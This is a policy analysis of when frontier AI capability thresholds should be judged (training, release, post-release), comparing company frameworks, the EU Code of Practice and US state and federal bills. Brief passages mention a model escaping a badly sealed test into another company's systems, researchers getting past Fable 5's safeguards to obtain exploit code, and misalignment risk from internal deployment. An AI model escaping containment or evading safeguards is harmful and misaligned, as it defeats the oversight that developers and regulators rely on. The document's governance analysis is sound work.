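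The arithmetic depended on measurements that Anthropic couldn't make. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic also completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It concluded that a three-month cycle led staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and extended the cycle to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

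The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It explained that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if, for example, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

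That version puts more weight on internal use than on training. Risk Reports must cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses in-house if it decides that they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model goes significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public. Because the 30 days start at the determination, Anthropic can use the model while staff are deciding and for another month before it publishes the analysis. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on an earlier check, a review process before internal deployment.

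Anthropic has sometimes taken on a duty without first deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. When a finding is this uncertain, it seems sensible for the duty to apply without waiting for it.

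OpenAI requires safeguards earlier for more severe capabilities. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework itself requires the Critical safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans". Presumably, this is because a High model does most of its damage through large numbers of users, while a Critical one is dangerous even inside the company. But a thief could misuse a High model too, so the division works only if the company also guards its weights well.

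In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying those levels to Astra but was also rewriting the framework, and it said the new version would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the 2025 rewrite for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but criticized it for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If a company can satisfy a rule with weak evidence, the rule commits it to little, even if it applies early.

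Google DeepMind started with a schedule much like Anthropic's. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In September 2025 it extended the safety reviews it had carried out before external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

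All of these companies judge their own unreleased models, and outsiders can rarely check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. These are outside experts with access like an employee's, so they could observe a model during training and internal use, which a tester who arrives shortly before release would miss. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Amodei also wants "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

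### What an early check is worth

Checks during training can justify adding precautions but not dropping any. Critics of early determinations can fairly object that a half-trained model hasn't yet had the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, so it may do badly on tests that it would do well on a month later. That is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but a much weaker reason to distrust an alarming one. If an unfinished model can already break into well-defended systems, the finished one very probably can too.

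Developers also abandon many training runs, and a regulator with a small staff could receive more notices than it can handle about models that are never finished. A high compute threshold prevents much of this, since a developer's many small experiments fall far below it. The unfinished weights from a very large abandoned run may still be worth stealing, so it would be reasonable to end the developer's duties only once it has deleted them.

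The objection with the most evidence is cost. Axios reported in July 2026 that soaring compute costs and the speed of development were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, and it reports that tighter security has brought great cost and delays to its research. Cheap automated tests help, but they usually involve less elicitation, so they are more likely to underrate a model. Anthropic had to choose between testing often and testing well, and that choice will be harder for a company with the same number of testers and more models. Testing when an event changes the risk, such as the addition of a new tool or a wider group of users, probably makes better use of testers' time than testing on a fixed schedule.

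Even a company that accepts these arguments may hesitate to act alone, because a pause during training would delay it while its rivals continued. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its promise. This is an argument for putting early duties into law so that they bind rivals too, which makes it important which companies the law covers.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release. On a simple reading, a company could therefore train a dangerous model, test it carelessly and use it internally for a year without having any obligations to the Commission. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests behind the 2026 incidents, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026).

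Andrš disagrees with the general assumption that models used only in-house are out of scope, and thinks the question matters especially for AI systems that build their own successors. The Commission's guidelines offer some support, since they count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' complaints would seem to qualify, as would one that screens job applicants in Europe. A model that does AI research is a harder case, because its developer would call the work research, while the Commission could reply that the company needs that work to produce its next product.

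The guidelines also treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and keeps for internal use a more dangerous research version, trained further from the same base. On this reading, the research version is part of a model already on the market, and the provider's duties arguably extend to it. This argument would fail if the company had pre-trained the research version separately. Whether those duties covered the internal-only model in the Hugging Face incident could therefore depend on which pre-training run it came from.

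The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exception probably doesn't apply here. Under the Act, such testing means a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory. A model that escapes a badly sealed test and enters another company's systems has reached the real world, but not as part of a planned trial.

The Code of Practice refers to models that signatories are developing or using as well as those they sell, but it can't extend the Act. California addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from it.

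By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, the companies can be expected to invoke the research exemption, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how much the exemption covers.

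## The case for deciding before release

Most AI laws tie their main duties to a model's release. Just before release, the model is finished, so testers no longer have to guess its capabilities from planned compute or a half-trained version. The developer can still delay the model, add safeguards, limit it to certain customers or shelve it. A week after release, millions of people may be using it, including some who want to do harm, and other businesses may have built products on it.

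Supporters of a check at release can accept that someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model. They can reply that developers need good security in any case, and that most people who would misuse a model can't do so until they have access to it.

### The comparison with medicines

The usual example of a release gate is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. Trials normally start with a few dozen people, then move to hundreds, then thousands, and the FDA can stop them along the way. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines how lessons from this system could apply to the oversight of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products.

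AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* points out that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that its product is safe, whereas enforcement after sale often comes too late to repair the harm. For a capability threshold, the burden of proof determines what happens when test results are unclear. An unclear result leads to more safeguards or a delay if the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, but the model is released if a regulator must show that it is above.

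The comparison with drug approval is imperfect, because a drug company seeks approval for a particular use, such as lowering blood pressure, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. AI Now Institute (2024) therefore argues that FDA-style review suits finished applications best, and that reviewing base models could be intractable. This is a good objection to making developers prove that a model is safe for every use, but a weaker one to a capability threshold, which only requires testers to find out whether the model can do any of a few dangerous things.

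A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer can keep retraining a model and giving it new tools. Drug trials take years, and a leading model may be out of date within a year.

### Why open-weight release is the last chance

Deciding before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept circulating copies.

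A developer that publishes weights also gives up most of its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machine. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but users can often remove it with a little fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to judge, before publishing the weights, what the model could do for someone who has altered it. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its staff fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High capability level.

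Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, one on its own servers and the other as open weights. Three months later, researchers show that both models can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The first company can block the dangerous questions that afternoon. The second can take down its download page and warn people, but anyone who already has the files can still use the model for this purpose. If a regulator then decided that both models had crossed the threshold, its decision would protect the public only from the model on the company's servers.

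The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly reflects this. It lists initially withholding a model's weights as a possible safeguard, which lets a developer learn from real use before taking a step it can't reverse. Signatories' commitment to protect a model's weights ends once they publish them. The Code also exempts models that are less capable than at least one open-weight model, so one mistaken decision to publish can remove the commitment to protect many weaker models.

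### The gate in the Code of Practice

The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, in which signatories identify and analyse the systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they must define tiers based on capability, which are effectively thresholds, and apply a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

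The Code also requires that testers try to draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and that they have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to or safer than one already put through the process, or the company searched early and found no one qualified.

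The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

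A company planning to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 would, ignoring holidays, have a schedule something like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Opens a 20-day public call for outside evaluators |
| 1 February | Testing begins |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm its safety framework |
| 26 February | Twentieth business day of testing |
| 1 March | Releases the model and sends an interim report |
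| 22 March | Last day for the full report |

The interim report must include the company's reasons for going ahead, but not the full test results, so the AI Office might not see those results until three weeks after release. This delay is tolerable for a model that the company can still withdraw, but it makes little sense for open weights. In that case, the AI Office should insist on the full report before anyone can download the weights.

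The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The Commission can still evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, either to check a provider's compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. But Article 92 does not require an evaluation before each release, and a provider might argue that the Commission can't evaluate a model that is still in research.

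### Testing by government institutes

The UK set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the US soon did the same. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, assessing its capabilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. They published their findings about four weeks after the release.

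These arrangements were voluntary, and neither institute could stop a release. The institutes' main advantage over an ordinary regulator is their expertise, including access to government specialists in weapons and hacking. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

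According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Developers that did not comply would face heavy daily fines. The proposal is closer to the FDA's system than any law now in force.

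### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. The framework must also cover how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house (Mayer Brown, 2025).

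Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every covered developer must include information such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

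Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

SB 53 does not empower California to block a release. A company could report that its model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds and release it at the same time. It would still have to be honest about the risk and follow its published framework, which it wrote itself. The threshold for coverage is also hard to change. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and instead required a state department to make annual recommendations to the legislature.

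The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to changes. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the earlier text and has no such prohibition.

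The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows California's law closely, with the same compute threshold and nearly the same report at deployment. It is stricter in some ways. For example, a developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can change what it requires at deployment without passing another law.

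### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has considered replacing these state laws with a national one. A June discussion draft, described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, would have required safety reports before deployment and audits by independent organizations licensed by CAISI. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same effort. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September.

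The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still requires the report before or at deployment. It counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that offered a model on its own servers and later decided to publish the weights would normally need a new report.

Only the biggest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of its models, and report at least every six months. It would not have to examine each model before release. But if it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

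The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

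| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New government power to block a dangerous model | None | None | Commerce Department orders |
| Maximum penalty for a missing report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines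 its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from releasing the model.

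Safety advocates generally prefer the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic conceded that this language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim still credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

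One reasonable argument for involving a court is that a judge could check an administration that misused its power to block the products of a company it disliked. Anthropic seems to have had this danger in mind. But its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for legal authority, beyond existing law and the proposals then in Congress, to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic's leaked draft gives the government much less authority than that suggests. The same disagreement appears to have held up a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were preparing. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to the news service Newsquawk, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl.

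The slower procedure would matter most for open weights. A developer could publish them while the department was still preparing its case, unless a judge quickly ordered the developer to wait. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be faster, but they would work only if the government knew about the danger in time, and the Act's transparency report might not arrive until the day of release.

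Neither bill would block a model just for crossing a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy framework from June proposes deciding which developers to cover based on their compute and on either their revenue or their research spending. But Anthropic (2026) says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

### Rushed tests and late reports

A release gate's most obvious weakness is that it comes when a company is most eager to ship. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

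A legal minimum for testing time would help, since it would bind a company's rivals too. The Code takes a step in this direction by mentioning 20 business days, but only as an example. The California and New York laws set no minimum. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it welcomed that the law would hold all covered models to practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. The law does this for publishing reports, but a company can still produce a compliant report after a week of hurried tests.

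Testers can also start earlier. Embedded evaluators, for example, could prepare their tests on unfinished versions and use the last few weeks before release to check what has changed. A check at release is therefore stronger when the company has also done some of the earlier checks.

Reports have been late as well. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety summary, called a model card, until about three weeks later. Under SB 53, a company that did this today could face a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law classes as "large". Under the FRONTIER Act, the same delay could cost about $21 million.

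### Tests built to pass

A company that knows which tests will decide a release can prepare for them. It may train the model to refuse the test questions without removing the underlying ability, or choose tests that are unlikely to block the release. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff who have spent a year on a model will naturally look harder for mistakes in a test that delays it than in one that clears it.

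The Code counters this with open-ended testing, which is harder to prepare for, and with samples that let the AI Office see what the model did. Independent evaluators should help too, but it matters who chooses them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would discourage lenient audits by having the government license verifiers and allowing it to revoke the license of one that approved inadequate safeguards.

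Under California and New York law, a company can pass more easily by raising its own threshold. Both states require it to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. This exposes the change to criticism, but the public may not see the justification until after the model is released.

### Which day counts as release

Companies often release a model in stages, first to a few trusted customers and later to everyone. Google defended the missing Gemini report by calling the model experimental, even though the public could already use it. If a company's duties begin at release, it can delay them by choosing what to call a release.

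New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so giving one paying customer access is enough. The law excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This exclusion is sensible, but a company could describe a large early-access program as an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion. It would also let a developer postpone publishing its report during a confidential deployment for security reasons, if it gave the report to the government by the time the deployment began.

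Releasing a model in stages, much as drugs are tested in phases, is often a good idea. A few hundred vetted users may discover an ability that testers missed, while the company can still keep the model from everyone else. Problems arise if the law requires a decision only before the first stage, because a finding that a model is safe enough for 50 banks to use under contract doesn't show that it is safe for the public. Each large increase in access should therefore require a new decision.

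Small updates cause a similar problem. Ten updates that each raise a model's score on a dangerous task by 5% together raise it by 63%, yet a company might not consider any of them substantial. New York requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report, so each company sets its own standard. The FRONTIER Act would have a government official set the criteria within 180 days of enactment. Whoever sets the criteria, the simplest protection is to compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, rather than with the previous release.

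## The case for deciding again after release

A developer that tests a model carefully before release learns what the model can do with the tools and test methods available at the time. Over the following months, users connect it to new software, researchers find better ways to draw out its abilities, and the developer usually keeps improving it. Supporters of repeated decisions therefore want every finding to remain open to revision for as long as people use the model.

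The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had earlier drawn lessons from drug approval about reviewing models before sale, also published a case for monitoring them afterwards. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that nobody can reliably anticipate many of AI's possible harms before a model comes into use. A system may perform differently in a new setting, or once someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator. Two AI systems may also affect each other in ways no one thought to test.

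Some of the harms they have in mind, such as widespread distrust during elections, depend mostly on how a society uses AI, and a capability threshold would not detect them. But their point about tools applies directly to thresholds. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous holds only for the tools that testers gave it, and after release, thousands of people will try others.

### What monitoring can and can't find

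Stein and Dunlop distinguish three kinds of information that become available after release: who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm results. The company that runs the model knows its direct customers, the firms that build products on it know more about how people use those products, and the people affected may be the first to notice harm.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to help connect this information. A workshop version of the paper, *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, gives the example of combining records of a model's reasoning with monitoring of social media for AI-generated text. The same approach could help show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. A developer might see a customer's model writing fragments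 of attack code, while a hospital sees only a break-in. Someone with both records could learn that the model had done something its testers thought it couldn't.

Experience in other industries suggests that collecting information is not enough. Stein and Dunlop say that incident reporting in healthcare works best with standardised corrective actions, and that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

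Monitoring is also limited because it records what people have done with a model, while a capability threshold concerns what they could do. If nobody has yet tried to make a weapon with a model, its usage records will look reassuring however dangerous it is. Real attempts are also hard to pick out. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day, ten of which are serious attempts to build a weapon, and a filter catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Staff would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms each day to find the ten real attempts.

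### Fixed dates, listed events or constant monitoring

A regulator can require a new decision at fixed intervals. This is easy to enforce, and it works even if the company would rather not retest. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold between tests without anyone noticing. If a company retests every six months and a crossing could happen at any time, the average delay is three months plus however long the tests take. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but encourage hurried testing, as Anthropic found with its three-month cycle.

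Alternatively, the regulator can list events that require a new decision, such as further training or the addition of a tool. This works well for changes the developer makes, since it can test the model before making them. It works less well for changes made by others. A student who posts better scaffolding online, for example, doesn't have to tell the developer, which may not notice for weeks.

Continuous monitoring can catch misuse within hours, but someone has to decide in advance which signals will lead to a new assessment. Monitoring is also expensive, and it misses abilities that nobody has used.

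The three designs fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to combine them. Listed events can cover the provider's own changes, monitoring can pick up some of what users do, and a fixed date catches some of what the other two miss.

### How the Code of Practice combines them

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses all three. Signatories assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life, which includes monitoring it from release until they retire it. Measure 3.5 lists example monitoring methods that signatories must take into account but don't have to use, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, public leaderboards, and searches of online forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Signatories that sell their own products built on the model must also monitor it in those products.

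Measure 3.5 also brings in outsiders. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, if there is one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The last of these matters most for a capability threshold, because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them. The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It chooses the evaluators using criteria that it must publish, and it doesn't have to give them this access if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process.

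The deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports then inform the assessment of the model.

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to revise its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. They also include better test methods, so a signatory may have to revisit its finding even if the model has not changed.

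Before releasing a model, the signatory must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. This is useful because a warning sign is harder to dismiss if the signatory described it in advance.

If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report, it must finish the full assessment and the report before making the change available. If it discovers something that calls for a new report, the deadline is "a reasonable amount of time". Whether or not either happens, it must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market.

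### One model's year

Imagine a company that has signed the Code and releases a model called Curlew in January 2027. The company measures cyber ability with hacking challenges that take an expert a full working day. It puts the threshold at solving half of them, and with its safety margin it acts at 40%. Ignoring public holidays, Curlew's year might go like this:

| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
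|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Curlew, which solves 20% of the challenges, goes on sale | A Model Report |
| 15 March | The company decides to add a web browser and a code terminal | A full assessment before customers get the tools |
| 14 April | With the tools, Curlew solves 30%; the company confirms its new report | Access to the report for the AI Office by 21 April |
| 8 June | A university team publishes scaffolding with which Curlew solves 55% | A new assessment and report in a reasonable time |
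| 9 July | The company confirms the result, limits hacking help to vetted customers and confirms another report | Access for the AI Office by 16 July |
| 11 January 2028 | A year has passed since release | A review of the company's safety framework by this date |
| 16 January 2028 | Six months have passed since the AI Office got the last report | Another report, unless an exception applies |

The company could launch the new tools on 15 April, six days before the report on them was due at the AI Office. As with the original release, the company has to complete its assessment before launching, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the assessment.

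The month after 8 June is more worrying, because anyone could pair Curlew with the published scaffolding while the company was still checking the result. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must also act when it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon be unacceptable, so the company should probably have restricted Curlew in June and lifted the restriction if the result turned out to be wrong.

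The company may be able to skip the six-month update in January 2028, because the Code waives it if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. If the company planned to launch a successor on 7 February, Curlew would need no new report, and the Code does not cover what happens if the launch then slips to May. Once a successor is out, Curlew may no longer be among the company's most capable models. The six-month rule would then stop applying to Curlew even if millions of people still used it, but the rules for the listed events would still apply.

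There is also an exception if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last report. (Affordances are what the model's setting allows it to do, such as using tools.) This could defeat much of the rule's purpose. Suppose neither the university team nor anyone else had published anything. The company had changed neither the weights nor the tools since April, so in October it could have said that nothing had changed and skipped the update. Yet new tests with the latest scaffolding might have shown that Curlew was above the threshold. The exception would be safer if a company had to rerun its main tests with current methods before relying on it.

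The final exception is for models that are similar to or safer than an already assessed "reference" model for every identified risk. If a late finding causes the reference model to lose its status, the company has six months to find another or put the model that relied on it through the full process. A mistake in assessing one reference model can therefore leave several models under-examined for quite a while.

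### Attaching duties to the company

The timing of threshold decisions matters less if a company's duties don't depend on any particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, whichever models they are working on. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

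A covered company would have duties before it trained its next model, while it used that model internally, and for as long as it sold the model. Nobody would have to establish when Curlew became dangerous in order to know whether its developer had to monitor it. Spending also changes more slowly than models do, and legislators can follow it more easily.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A drug's manufacturer normally can't make it riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They argue that AI is more like the bank's product, and that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Risk can also come from combining models. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Separate findings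 on each model could leave out what the two can do together.

Their most important argument about timing is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous properties in its model if it comes under regulation only when the model shows them. Under an entity-based rule, the company is already regulated, so it loses less by finding them.

This solves only part of the problem, because someone must still decide whether Curlew needs stronger filters or better protection against theft, and a company may still avoid a test whose result would force it to add them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may depend on a model's properties. A spending threshold also misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distillation. Entity-based rules therefore seem best for standing duties such as monitoring, retesting and reporting, while the strictness of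 each model's safeguards should be based on capability findings. California's law, which includes a revenue test, already partly takes this approach.

A more recent proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organization, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such an organization could presumably change its rules on retesting faster than a legislature could.

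### What can be done after a late finding

If a provider runs a model on its own servers and discovers late that the model has crossed a threshold, it can add filters, train the model to refuse more requests, or limit the dangerous functions to customers whose identity it has checked. If the danger depends on a particular tool or on long periods of work, the provider can remove the tool or cap the inference compute that each customer may use. The model keeps the underlying ability, so it remains over the threshold, but these measures may reduce the risk enough for it to stay on sale.

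If they don't, Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" and then repeat the assessment. Under the AI Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting a system back from those who already have it or disabling it. Switching off a model on the provider's own servers does both. If a customer runs a copy on its own machines under contract, the provider has to get the customer to delete it. A recall can't work for a model with open weights, as the previous section explained.

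### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest case of a government cutting off a released model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

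Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. But a senior government official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

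On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

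The case shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, even one with a huge number of users. It is less useful as an example of a capability discovered after release, because Anthropic knew before release that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking. The later question was whether the public could use that ability. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon report was weak evidence that they could, since it exposed nothing that people couldn't get from other models.

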